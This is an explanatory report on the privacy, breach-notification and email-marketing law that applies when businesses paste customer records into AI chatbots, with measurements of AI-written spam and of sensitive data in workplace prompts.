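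The Court of Justice of the EU ruled against the SRB on its duty to inform. The Court held that this duty is part of the relationship between the controller and the person whose data it collects, so it applies from the moment of collection and is assessed from the controller's point of view. Whether Deloitte could identify anyone made no difference. The shop must therefore tell Maria which companies will receive her data, even if they receive only C-0417.

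How the ruling affects the shop's other duties depends on what remains in the row. A provider can learn almost nothing from "C-0417, burr grinder" about who bought the grinder. Adding a birthday, a late delivery in March and a husband's surgery makes the row much easier to connect to one person. The provider may also have the missing information elsewhere. An employee who pasted the uncoded list last month, or who later asks the chatbot to put the names back, has given the provider the means to identify the customers. Google might even hold the shop's receipt to Maria in her Gmail account. Whether it could reasonably match the receipt to the row depends on the effort involved and on whether the law or its contract forbids it.

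The GDPR could therefore apply to the shop's handling of a carefully coded list but not to the provider's. The shop would still be unwise to drop its processing contract, because a single name left in a notes column would make the GDPR apply to the provider too.

### When an unauthorised paste is a breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to it. An employee who emails a customer list to the wrong address has caused a breach, even if no hacker was involved, and pasting the list into a chatbot can also cause one.

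The Dutch data-protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, addressed chatbots in *Caution* (2024), a statement that the law firm Alston & Bird dates to 6 August. The regulator had received several breach reports about employees entering personal data into AI chatbots, including patients' medical data at a general practice and a file containing customers' addresses at a telecommunications company. It considers this a data breach if it violates the employer's rules. If the employer's policy allows it, the regulator does not consider it a breach, but says it is often still unlawful.

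A sole trader who pastes their whole customer list into a free chatbot account has broken no employer's rule, so there would be no breach to report, even though the customers are no better off than if an employee had done it. The sole trader could still have violated the rules on legal basis, minimisation and notice.

The statement doesn't distinguish between consumer and business accounts. The distinction matters when a shop has a business account and lets staff draft text with it, but forbids them to enter customer data. If an employee enters the customer list anyway, this is a breach under the Dutch test. The shop could reply that the data stayed within companies it had approved, and that the provider is a processor bound by contract.

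The argument for the Dutch position starts with Article 32, which requires a controller to ensure that staff act only on its instructions. An instruction not to paste customer data therefore limits what an employee is authorised to do. Regulators treat it as a breach when a hospital worker looks up a neighbour's file, even on an approved system and computer, which would make little sense if such limits did not matter. The Dutch approach is also easy for staff to apply, because they need to know only the rule and not the terms of the contract. The approach also makes staff more likely to tell the owner while there is still time to delete the chat.

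The argument for the contract position is that the GDPR lets a controller use a processor without asking customers' permission each time. If the shop already keeps its spreadsheet in Microsoft's cloud and an employee pastes it into Microsoft 365 Copilot under the same contract, the data move between two services run by the same processor. The employee has broken a rule, but no outsider has learned anything. The snooping hospital worker's case is different, because the worker reads the neighbour's file for private reasons and learns confidential information. Requiring a report of every such paste would also overwhelm regulators with low-risk cases.

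The contract argument is the stronger one when the contract covers this kind of data and the employee was doing the shop's work. It fails for a personal account, because the shop has no agreement with the provider. It also doesn't establish whether the shop needed to paste the birthdays. The choice between the two positions affects reporting less than it first appears, because if a breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, the shop need only record it internally.

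| What happened | Dutch test | Contract argument | Likely duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee uses a personal account against the rules | Breach | Breach, as no contract exists | Often, especially with health notes |
| Employee uses the shop's business account against the rules | Breach | No unauthorised disclosure | Usually none, but record it |
| Owner allows personal accounts | No breach, often unlawful | No processing contract | None for the paste itself |
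| Sole trader pastes the list into a personal account | No breach, often unlawful | No processing contract | None for the paste itself |

### The 72-hour clock

A controller must currently notify its regulator of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people (LexBlog, 2025). It must do so "without undue delay and where feasible not later than 72 hours", in wording quoted by the legal news site Mondaq. The clock starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach, even if the records were pasted earlier.

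Suppose the employee pastes the list into a personal ChatGPT account on Tuesday 1 December 2026, against the shop's rules. The owner sees the chat on the employee's screen at 10 a.m. on Monday 7 December. The 72 hours start then and end at 10 a.m. on Thursday 10 December.

If the owner has only heard a rumour of a breach, EU regulators allow a short investigation. Their guidance treats the controller as aware once the controller is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data. The employee knew about the paste from the start but may not have recognised it as a breach. A shop can't rely on this for long, because in the same guidance regulators expect controllers to have procedures for detecting breaches and reporting them to the right person.

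The owner should use the three days to find out what was in the list, whether training was switched on and whether copies remain outside the chat, for example in ChatGPT's file library. Deleting any copies lowers the risk but can't undo the disclosure. The notification must describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records, the likely consequences and the measures taken. The shop can report what it knows and add the rest later. If it misses the deadline, it must explain the delay.

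Customers have a separate right to be told of a breach when the risk to them is high. A leak of names and coffee purchases would rarely pose a high risk, but a leak of a list with health remarks might. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, when an employee leaks data through a chatbot against the rules, the employer must in many cases tell both the regulator and the people affected. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns that failing to notify may lead to fines, which the GDPR caps at €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A fine on a small shop should be far lower, since regulators must keep fines proportionate.

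### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changes to several of these rules in its Digital Omnibus package in November 2025. Controllers would have to tell regulators only about breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. Bright Defense, a compliance company, confirmed in August that the 72-hour rule still applied (*EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, 2026). The higher threshold would matter more to the shop than the extra day, because the shop would probably no longer have to report an employee pasting names and purchases into a chatbot.

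The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. According to heise online's *Digital "Omnibus"*, its proposal would let organisations pass pseudonymised data to third parties that cannot identify anyone from it, and the Commission would decide which methods are secure. This would give the shop a stronger legal case for sending a coded list. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, an overview of the negotiations, reports that the EU's data-protection authorities opposed the new definition in February 2026 but supported the changes on breaches.

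National governments agreed their position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the present definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. Talks between the institutions can't begin until the European Parliament has a position too. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that negotiations in the Parliament had paused because of disagreements within its largest group, the EPP. The shop therefore has to plan under the existing rules.

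### Singapore's guidelines for organisations that use chatbots

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission addressed organisations in the shop's position more directly in its guidelines on personal data in generative AI, issued on 20 July 2026. The guidelines distinguish between companies that make models, those that build systems from them and the "system deployers" that use those systems. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development*, deployers bear primary responsibility for choosing a system that lets them meet their legal duties. They must get enough information about the model makers' and system builders' safeguards, and decide what they want to use the data for and how much they need.

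The June draft was more detailed. Drew Network Asia's *Singapore* (2026) reports that under this draft, the data a deployer must protect included prompts and generated outputs, and deployers were expected to teach users which types of data they may enter. A deployer could, for example, allow only certain categories of personal data. The coffee shop would then tell staff that they may enter product groups but not staff notes.

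The draft also separated a model provider's roles much as the GDPR does. A provider that runs the model on a customer's behalf is a "data intermediary" with limited duties, but one that collects prompts to develop its models has the full set, and the same company can have both roles. Under the final guidelines, a vague notice that people's data may be used for "new product development" is not enough to obtain consent for large-scale training, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

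The guidelines are advisory, but they interpret binding law, and Rajah & Tann Asia expects the regulator to rely heavily on them when deciding whether an organisation has broken that law.

### Duties in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so the shop's duties depend on its state, size and industry. The best-known state law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, applies to businesses with annual revenue above roughly $26.6 million, those that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 residents or households, and those that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. A shop with 2,000 customers would usually be exempt, but a retail chain might be covered.

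Under the California law, a chatbot provider counts as a covered business's "service provider" only if a written contract limits it to specified business purposes. The contract must forbid the provider to sell the data and, with some exceptions, to use it outside its direct relationship with the business or combine it with data from other sources. Without such a contract, the provider is a third party. Because the law defines a sale as an exchange for money or "other valuable consideration", customers could argue that a business sells their data when it gives that data to a free chatbot that trains on it. The business would have to tell customers about a sale and let them opt out. Under the law's own minimisation rule, the use of personal information must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose.

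Federal health privacy law applies only to certain types of organisation. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. A coffee shop is none of these, so HIPAA doesn't protect its note about the husband's surgery. By contrast, a dental clinic that wanted to email its patients about teeth whitening would need a "business associate agreement" with the chatbot's provider before pasting patient records. With limited exceptions, it would also need each patient's written authorisation to use the records for marketing. Some states protect health information that HIPAA doesn't. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information held by ordinary businesses, including small ones, and could apply to the coffee shop's note.

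In finance, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act applies to banks and to many smaller businesses, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires the non-bank firms under its authority to choose service providers that can protect customer information, bind them by contract and check on them periodically. Since May 2024, these firms must also notify the Commission within 30 days of discovering that someone has acquired the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without their authorisation. If an employee of a tax preparer pasted 2,000 client records into a personal chatbot account, the preparer would have to consider whether the provider had "acquired" them under this rule. If so, the preparer would have to notify the Commission, whereas the coffee shop might break no federal privacy rule by pasting its own customer records.

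## Rules on sending the email, and measurements of AI-written bulk mail

A shop can lawfully give its customer list to a chatbot and still break the law by sending the email the chatbot writes. The shop's right to email a customer depends on how it got the address and whether the customer has opted out. The records pasted into the chatbot usually don't include either fact.

### The EU's consent rule and its exception for customers

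The EU's ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law that applies alongside the GDPR, requires an organisation to get a person's consent before sending them marketing email. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies direct marketing rules under ePrivacy Directive* describes this rule and its main exception, the soft opt-in. According to Chambers' *Relaxation of the rules on direct marketing*, a business may email a customer without consent if it obtained the address in the context of a sale, advertises similar products or services, and gives the customer a clear, easy and free way to refuse. The directive requires the business to offer that refusal when it collects the address and in every message.

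Maria therefore falls under the exception only if the shop let her decline marketing when she bought the grinder. If it didn't, the exception doesn't apply, even if the winter newsletter has an unsubscribe link. The newsletter must also advertise products similar to what she bought. Coffee beans would probably qualify, but kitchen furniture might not.

In November 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the scope of the exception (*Sag C-654/23 Inteligo Media*, 2025). The Bucharest Court of Appeal had referred questions about a Romanian online publisher. Readers who registered for a free account could open a limited number of articles and received a daily newsletter. The emails encouraged them to upgrade to a paid subscription, according to *CJEU Clarifies Why Not All Unsolicited Newsletter Emails Require Prior Consent* (Ravia and Hammer, 2025). The Romanian data-protection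 authority had fined the publisher about €9,000 because it considered the readers' consent invalid.

The Court treated the newsletter as direct marketing even though it was largely informational. datenrecht.ch's *EuGH C-654/23 Einwilligungsfreier Versand von Werbung an Newsletter-Abonnenten* quotes the judgment's definition of direct marketing, which covers messages that have a commercial aim and address a consumer directly and individually. A chatbot can easily turn a sales pitch into friendly advice, but an email that tells Maria how to clean her grinder and ends with a link to the winter range is still marketing.

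The publisher nevertheless won on the exception. Taylor Wessing's *European Court of Justice backs the Advocate General* (2025) explains that the Court held that opening a free account can count as a "sale" because indirect payment is enough. The free articles served to promote the paid subscription. The Court also held that a sender who meets the exception's conditions needs no separate legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, according to Reed Smith's *ECJ rules on soft opt-in for freemium newsletters*. A data-protection regulator had previously taken the opposite view, and Chambers notes that businesses therefore had to do a time-consuming legitimate-interest test even for existing customers.

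Lawyers disagree about how generous the ruling is. Chambers presents it as a relaxation, whereas Pinsent Masons warns that businesses can no longer assume free sign-ups are exempt from consent. Their readings probably differ because the free service in the case was linked to a paid one. Someone who registers for a free brewing course that promotes the shop's grinders might now count as a customer, while someone who joins a mailing list unconnected to anything for sale might not. The case also didn't involve giving customers' details to another company to write the newsletter, so the shop would be wise to keep a legal basis for pasting those details into a chatbot.

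### When a customer objects

Article 21 of the GDPR gives everyone the right to object to direct marketing at any time. Lawyers call this right absolute because the shop can't weigh the objection against its own interests, as it could with most other uses of data. Maria can object without giving a reason, even though she once consented. The shop must tell her about the right no later than its first message to her, clearly and separately from other information.

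The right also covers profiling for direct marketing, meaning the automated use of Maria's data to assess things like her tastes. If she objects, the shop must stop emailing her and stop using her purchases to prepare marketing aimed at her. Her row therefore shouldn't be in the next batch the employee pastes, even if someone plans to remove her message before sending.

Pasting customer records into a chatbot makes it easy to email people who have unsubscribed. Newsletter software normally records who has unsubscribed and skips them, but a spreadsheet that an employee exported in the spring won't show who unsubscribed in the summer. The chatbot will write a message for every row it receives. If the employee then sends the messages from an ordinary email account, nothing checks the addresses against the current unsubscribe list. The shop can keep Maria's address on that list after she objects,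 because it needs the address to know not to write to her.

### Britain and the United States

The UK has kept the EU's consent rule and customer exception in its Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations. The British exception is slightly wider because it also covers addresses obtained during negotiations for a sale. But British courts don't have to follow *Inteligo Media*, so a free account may not count as a sale in the UK. The UK GDPR contains the same right to object to marketing.

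The maximum fine for breaking the UK rules was £500,000 until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised it to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU leaves penalties for breaking its email rules to member states, but ignoring an objection under the GDPR can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover.

By contrast, the US federal CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a business send commercial email to people who never asked for it, under certain conditions. The sender's name and routing information must be accurate, and the subject line must not mislead. The sender must include a valid postal address, explain how to opt out and, unless the recipient agreed in advance to receive the message, identify it as an advertisement. The sender must honour an opt-out within ten business days and can't charge for it or demand any personal information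 beyond an email address.

These conditions apply to a single commercial email as well as to a mass mailing. A chatbot asked for a "warm, personal message" may well write what looks like a private note, with no postal address or opt-out, and the employee would have to add both. The maximum penalty, set by the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, is $53,088 per email. For 2,000 emails that comes to about $106 million, although a small shop would be very unlikely to face a penalty close to that.

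### The same message to three people

Suppose the shop emails one offer from its winter range to Maria, Jonas and Amélie. Jonas asked for the price of an espresso machine two years ago and gave his email address, but never bought anything. Amélie runs a café as a sole trader, and an employee copied her address from the café's website. None of the three has given consent or objected.

| Recipient | EU | UK | US |
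|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, who bought a grinder | Allowed if the shop offered her an opt-out at the sale and repeats it in the email | Same as EU | Allowed |
| Jonas, who asked for a price | Consent needed on the safer reading | Allowed if the shop offered him an opt-out when he enquired | Allowed |
| Amélie, whose address the shop copied | Consent needed | Consent needed | Allowed |

The American column applies to an honest message with a postal address and an opt-out. Copying Amélie's address doesn't by itself violate CAN-SPAM, but a sender who automatically harvests addresses from websites that forbid it can face heavier penalties if the message also breaks other parts of the Act.

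Jonas is the hardest case. The EU directive refers to a sale but not to enquiries, so the shop would have to argue that asking for a price is part of the context of a sale. *Inteligo Media* gives that argument little support, because the publisher's readers had at least received a service. In Britain, the shop could rely on the word "negotiations", though an old question about opening hours wouldn't be enough.

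In Europe, whether the shop needs Amélie's consent depends partly on the legal form of her business. The EU's consent rule protects individuals, and each member state decides how far to protect companies. Britain requires no consent for email to a limited company, but treats a sole trader as an individual. If Amélie's café were a British limited company, the shop could email her there without consent, although she could still object to the shop using an address that contains her name.

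If the email said "offer ends tonight" and the offer continued the next day, all three jurisdictions could treat it as deceptive, even if the shop sent it only to Maria. EU consumer law bans false claims that an offer will be available only for a very limited time. In *Brown v. Old Navy*, a case about retail promotions, the Washington Supreme Court ruled in April 2025 that the state's commercial-email law forbids any false or misleading information in a subject line. A business can therefore break that law by putting an invented deadline in a subject line, even if the recipient agreed to receive its mail.

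### Limits set by mailbox providers

A lawful email may still not reach the inbox. Since February 2024, Google has applied stricter rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, and Yahoo introduced similar rules for bulk senders at the same time. These senders must authenticate their mail through three systems. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, and DMARC checks that the visible sender's domain matches one verified by SPF or DKIM and specifies how to handle mail that fails. Marketing messages need a one-click unsubscribe link, and senders must honor unsubscribe requests within two days, much sooner than CAN-SPAM requires. Microsoft has required the same authentication from high-volume senders to Outlook.com since May 2025.

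Google also tells senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1 per cent and never to let it reach 0.3 per cent. The 0.3 per cent limit applies to small senders too. If 900 of the shop's customers use Gmail and all the messages reach their inboxes, one complaint makes the rate 0.11 per cent and three make it 0.33 per cent. Personal messages that mention a late delivery or a husband's surgery could easily provoke three complaints.

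Mailbox providers have a good reason to treat sales email with suspicion. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also filters email, used a language model to sort malicious messages and found that many imitate business sales outreach, offering "special deals" to get recipients to click a harmful link or hand over a password. An honest email about discounted grinders can resemble these messages. In a test that Teesside University describes, urgency markers and sentence complexity were critical in flagging phishing, so a filter that checks style might also flag an honest pitch that hurries its readers. But the test used only 63 emails and one model, GPT-4, so the result may not hold for other email services or newer models.

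A shop has few ways to challenge a spam filter's decision. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare spam filtering with ad blocking and other technologies that promised to act for their users. They find that inboxes improved substantially while the organised ability to contest how filters work collapsed, and they describe the industry forum on email delivery as closed to outsiders.

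### What chatbot providers forbid

The main providers prohibit spam and some misuse of personal data in their terms. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bans using its services for fraud, scams, spam or impersonation, and for profiling people through their private or sensitive information without their authorisation. Anthropic's September 2025 policy forbids helping to generate or distribute spam, and violating privacy rights under applicable law. Google's December 2024 policy for generative AI forbids facilitating spam and phishing, and violating others' rights, for example by using personal data without legally required consent. Microsoft's consumer agreement bans spam, which it defines broadly as unwanted or unsolicited bulk messages, and violating other people's data-protection rights.

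These policies still let the shop ask for help with ordinary marketing. Most readers of the policies would accept an email to Maria under the customer exception, but some doubt remains under Microsoft's definition because she never asked for it. Pasting in the note about her husband's surgery to make the pitch more persuasive comes much closer to the profiling that OpenAI forbids.

The providers also have little evidence to help them enforce the rules. A request to "write to these fifty customers about our winter range" looks the same whether the recipients bought grinders last month or an employee copied their addresses from websites. A provider also cannot normally see who has unsubscribed.

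### How much spam AI writes

The most careful measurement of AI-written bulk mail so far covers spam and fraud, not lawful newsletters. Wei Hao and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of emails that the security company Barracuda Networks had detected as unwanted or malicious. The emails date from February 2022 to April 2025, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). dblp's *IMC 2025* (2025) lists the resulting paper, *Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?*, among those from that year's ACM Internet Measurement Conference.

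The researchers couldn't know who or what had written any particular email, so they assumed that people had written nearly all emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If a detector attributed one of those emails to AI, they counted it as a false alarm, and used the count to estimate the detector's false alarm rate. They tested three detection methods this way, and also on AI-written emails they had generated themselves. All three methods showed a steady rise in AI use after ChatGPT's release.

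Using the most precise method, the team estimated that AI had written at least 51 per cent of the spam and 14 per cent of the business email compromise attacks by April 2025. In a business email compromise, a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts at work, often a superior, and typically asks for a wire transfer. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, said in Columbia Magazine's *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here’s How to Get Ready* (2026) that these criminals often break into a company's network first to study its finances and reporting lines. This may explain the gap, since a chatbot saves the most labour when a sender needs many messages and little research.

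How far to trust such shares depends on the detector's two error rates, which Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define. The false positive rate, *f*, is the proportion of human-written text that a detector attributes to AI. The false negative rate, *m*, is the proportion of AI-written text that it attributes to a person. If the true share of AI-written emails is *p*, the detector will flag a share *q*:

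*q* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Rearranging gives *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*). Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human emails and misses 20 per cent of AI emails. If it flags 51 per cent of spam, the true share is about 63 per cent, and if it flags 14 per cent of the fraud emails, the true share is about 16 per cent. A method that rarely flags human emails but misses some AI text therefore tends to underestimate the true share, which is why the team wrote "at least".

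False alarms would distort the fraud figure more than the spam figure. If the imaginary detector flagged 10 per cent of human emails and missed no AI text, the true AI-written share would be about 46 per cent for spam and 4 per cent for fraud. Testing on old emails guards against this, but only if people still write as they did in 2022. People who have picked up a chatbot's phrases or use grammar tools might trigger more false alarms today.

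Detectors can also fail when writers try to evade them. *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High Stakes Environments* (2026), from the University of Florida's FICS Research institute, reports that a simple change to the language model left commercial detectors unable to tell its text from human writing. The study looked at academic papers, but spammers have an even stronger reason to disguise their text. If any succeeded, the true share of AI-written mail would be higher than the estimate.

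The emails also came only from customers of one security company, Barracuda, mostly in countries where English is widely spoken, and included only messages it had caught. The 51 per cent is therefore AI's share of those messages, not of all email or all marketing email. If AI helps some spam get past filters, as the researchers suspect, the count misses those messages.

The texts give some idea of why spammers use AI. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than those written by people. Some were reworded versions of the same email, which Barracuda compares to marketers testing two versions of an advertisement. The AI-written emails were no more urgent in tone than the human-written ones, and Cidon said the team found no evidence of entirely new forms of trickery.

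### Claims of a surge since then

Security vendors published more dramatic claims in 2026, but they disagree about when AI-written phishing became common. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) reports that the software company Kaseya considers AI to have been the default way of writing malicious email in 2025. SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security* reports that the *Phishing Trends Report 2026* from Hoxhunt, which trains employees to recognise phishing, describes AI-generated phishing as low in volume until a sudden surge in December 2025.

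Some of the disagreement probably comes from counting different things. A company that filters email sees all the attacks it catches, while one that trains employees may see mainly those that employees report. "Using AI" can also mean anything from correcting a sentence to generating the whole message. Since these companies sell protection against such attacks, their claims are weaker evidence than the conference paper, which tested its detectors against emails from before ChatGPT. But the paper's figures stop in April 2025, and the share may well have risen since.

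The number of wire-transfer email attacks rose by 88 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and the average amount criminals tried to steal rose by 45 per cent to $61,732, according to the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. These figures don't show why attacks increased. Criminals may have used chatbots to send more of them, or may have found the fraud more profitable.

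### AkiraBot, and where the personal details come from

SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot* describes spam software that had promoted a dubious search-optimisation service since September 2024. The software targeted more than 400,000 websites, mostly those of small and medium-sized businesses, and successfully sent messages to at least 80,000 of them through contact forms and live-chat windows instead of email. An OpenAI model wrote each message using text from the recipient's website, so that it seemed to come from someone who had looked at the business. The varied wording also made the messages harder to filter.

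SentinelLABS found the operation through the spammers' own files, which included their instructions to the model and logs of the sites they had reached. It could therefore tell both that AI wrote the messages and what information the model used, which a detector can't do from the text alone. OpenAI confirmed that distributing its output as spam violates its policies and disabled the API key involved, months after the earliest files SentinelLABS found. The spammers apparently didn't need a customer list, because the websites were public.

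Individuals can now do something similar on a smaller scale. The novelist Robin Sloan complains of promotional emails that praise obscure details of his work, then ask him to look at a new app or publication. He considers them worse than a standard mass mailing because they are dishonest about the sender's interest in him. This is one person's account, and he infers from the style that AI wrote the emails.

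*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examined 6,000 emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's collection and classified 3,937 as targeted phishing. These scored 8.6 per cent on personalisation, compared with 75 to 92 per cent for emails that language models wrote for the study. Even targeted phishing may therefore contain few personal details, although some of the collected emails may also have been written with AI help. The scores do not measure how well more personal messages work.

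A detector that finds AI-written text can't show whether the sender gave a chatbot any personal data. Suppose Maria receives an AI-written email asking how she likes her burr grinder. The shop could have produced the same email by pasting her whole customer record into ChatGPT or by using a template with merge fields. A fraudster could also have produced it after learning about the purchase from a stolen customer list or from a review Maria posted online.

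## Logs, workplace monitoring and surveys of what staff paste

Evidence of how often staff give customer records to chatbots comes from academic studies of conversations that users agreed to share, security companies' monitoring of their business clients' browsers and networks, and surveys of employees. The published figures range from under 3 per cent to 77 per cent, largely because they measure different things.

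Counts of prompts, conversations, files or employees don't show how many customers were affected. Suppose the coffee shop's employee pastes the 2,000 records into one chat in forty batches. A monitoring company that counts prompts will record forty disclosures, while one that counts conversations will record one. If the employee uploads the spreadsheet instead, a monitoring company will record one file. A survey will record one employee, however many lists that person pastes in a year.

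### Conversations with a free research chatbot

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined WildChat, a collection of one million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. WildChat's creators gave people free access to the models, without an account, in return for permission to publish their chats. Mireshghallah's team sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one per internet address so that heavy users wouldn't dominate, and ran a commercial Microsoft tool on them to detect personal identifiers.

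The tool found at least one identifier in more than 70 per cent of queries. Most were names of people and organisations, while email addresses were among the rarest. WildChat's curators had already removed some personal details with a rule-based program, which tends to miss details that are not neatly formatted but probably deleted many email addresses, because they follow a fixed pattern. The rarity of email addresses is therefore weak evidence that few WildChat users pasted customer lists, which are full of them.

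The 70 per cent figure is also a poor measure of real people's exposure. Much of WildChat is fiction, and the tool can't distinguish invented characters from real people. It sometimes mislabelled computer code as organisations or web addresses. None of the strings it labelled as international bank account numbers were account numbers, but most were access tokens for online services, which are also sensitive. The researchers checked the results by hand and dropped the categories with the most errors.

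The study is more useful as evidence that people disclose other people's data. One user pasted a work email that gave the price a named negotiator had agreed to. Another, apparently a university teacher, asked for a recommendation letter and supplied the student's courses and a mark. Prompts asking for help with messages often contained private emails and texts copied word for word, especially about work and money. About 48 per cent of translation requests contained an identifier. The researchers also tried to count quoted emails and messages separately, a category that would have been close to pasted customer correspondence. They dropped it because GPT-4, which did the labelling, was right less than 70 per cent of the time.

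WildChat's users were not representative of office staff. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some chose the service to hide their activity from OpenAI, for example when writing erotic stories or trying to get around the models' safeguards. A salesperson who already had a ChatGPT account had little reason to use the service.

The security company Harmonic Security classified 1.9 million minutes of chatbot sessions for *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026). Sales and marketing teams accounted for 17.5 per cent of those minutes, second only to legal and governance teams, according to CIO Influence's *Employees Use Their Personal AI Accounts for Work 64% of the Time*. According to 01net's article of the same title, the data cover seven weeks ending in April 2026, and a language model classified the sessions.

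Zscaler, which inspects companies' internet traffic for security threats, found much lower shares. Its *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026) attributes 6.9 per cent of AI traffic to marketing and 0.4 per cent to sales. But Zscaler assigned each application to the department that uses it most, so a salesperson's ChatGPT session could count towards engineering or IT.

### What the security companies count

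Harmonic and its competitor LayerX sell browser extensions that can monitor what employees type, paste and upload. Zscaler checks traffic as it passes through its own network. All three use rules or a classifier to label text as sensitive, then flag or block it. This monitoring records what people do, including things they might not admit in a survey. But these companies, like the email-security vendors, profit from alarming totals, so they have an incentive to define sensitive data broadly.

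Cyberhaven, another company in this market, has the broadest definition of sensitive data. It counts whatever each client has labelled as sensitive, but leaves out clients who label everything. Its *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) draws on 222 companies and reports that 39.7 per cent of interactions with AI tools involve sensitive data. If a client labels every document from its sales department as sensitive, a request to shorten a product description counts as much as a pasted customer list. According to SC Media's *Almost a quarter of the files workers upload to AI*, Cyberhaven's figure in 2024 was up to 27.4 per cent. Some of the rise since then could come from clients labelling more of their data.

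LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 6.48 per cent, but that is the share of conversations containing sensitive data. Conversations averaged 5.09 prompts, so if each sensitive conversation contained only one sensitive prompt, about 1.3 per cent of prompts (6.48 / 5.09) would be sensitive. This is the minimum, and the share would be higher if employees pasted sensitive data more than once in the same conversation.

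The table also includes LayerX's *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025* (2025) and three sets of figures from Harmonic: *New Research* (2025), *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025) and *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026).

| Company and period | Unit | Sensitive share | What counts as sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Security, late 2024 | Prompts | 8.5% | Customer, employee, legal, financial and security data; sensitive code |
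| Harmonic Security, April to June 2025 | Prompts | 4.4% | Similar, including business deals |
| Harmonic Security, April to June 2025 | Files | 22% | Same |
| Harmonic Security, all of 2025 | Prompts and files together | 2.6% | Similar, with code and legal text the largest groups |
| LayerX, 2025 report | Files | 40% | Personal or payment-card data |
| LayerX, 2026 report | Conversations | 6.5% | Personal, financial, IT and security data |
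| Cyberhaven, 2025 | Interactions, including prompts and pastes | 39.7% | Whatever the client labels as sensitive |

Some of these figures count blocked attempts. Harmonic Security's press release on its spring 2025 results, *22% of All Files and 4.37% of Prompts Submitted to GenAI tools*, quotes chief executive Alastair Paterson as saying that the sensitive data "never actually left any customer tenant" because the company's product had stopped it. Without such a product, the same attempts would have sent the data to the chatbot's provider. Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* notes that every organisation in that sample had installed Harmonic's tools, so exposure elsewhere could be higher.

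Harmonic's figures come from browser extensions, so they also exclude mobile apps and programs that call a model directly. They wouldn't include an employee who photographs a customer list with a chatbot's phone app.

### Why Harmonic's figures fell

Harmonic's rate for prompts fell from 8.5 per cent in late 2024 to 4.4 per cent the following spring, and its combined rate for prompts and files was 2.6 per cent for all of 2025. These figures are not enough to conclude that staff had become more careful.

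The late-2024 figures are the most worrying for customers. According to THE Journal's *1 in 10 AI Prompts Could Expose Sensitive Data*, 45.8 per cent of the sensitive prompts risked exposing customer data, including billing and login details. That is a share of the 8.5 per cent, so it comes to 3.9 per cent of all prompts, or about one in 26. (The headline's "1 in 10" is itself generous, since 8.5 per cent is closer to one in 12.)

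A year later, customer data made up only 3 per cent of sensitive exposures, according to Harmonic Security's *GenAI in the Enterprise* (2025), which covers July to September 2025. If that share held all year, customer data made up less than 0.1 per cent of all prompts and uploads in 2025, roughly a fiftieth of the earlier rate. Office workers are unlikely to have changed their habits that much in a year.

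Harmonic's autumn 2025 breakdown had a separate category for general personal data, which the 2024 one lacked. That category held 15 per cent of sensitive exposures. Harmonic Security's *Over a Quarter (26%) of Uploads to GenAI Tools Contain Sensitive Data* describes it as including everyday identifiers such as names and addresses, some of which probably belong to customers. But even if the whole category were customer data, customer data's share of all prompts and uploads would rise only to about 0.5 per cent, an eighth of the 2024 figure.

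The choice of tools explains some of the remaining gap. The 2024 study covered tens of thousands of prompts to products such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. The 2025 dataset has 22,458,240 prompts and uploads to 665 tools. More than a quarter of these prompts and uploads went to translation and design software, which rarely receives anything Harmonic considers sensitive. Without them, the sensitive share for 2025 would be about 3.5 per cent instead of 2.6.

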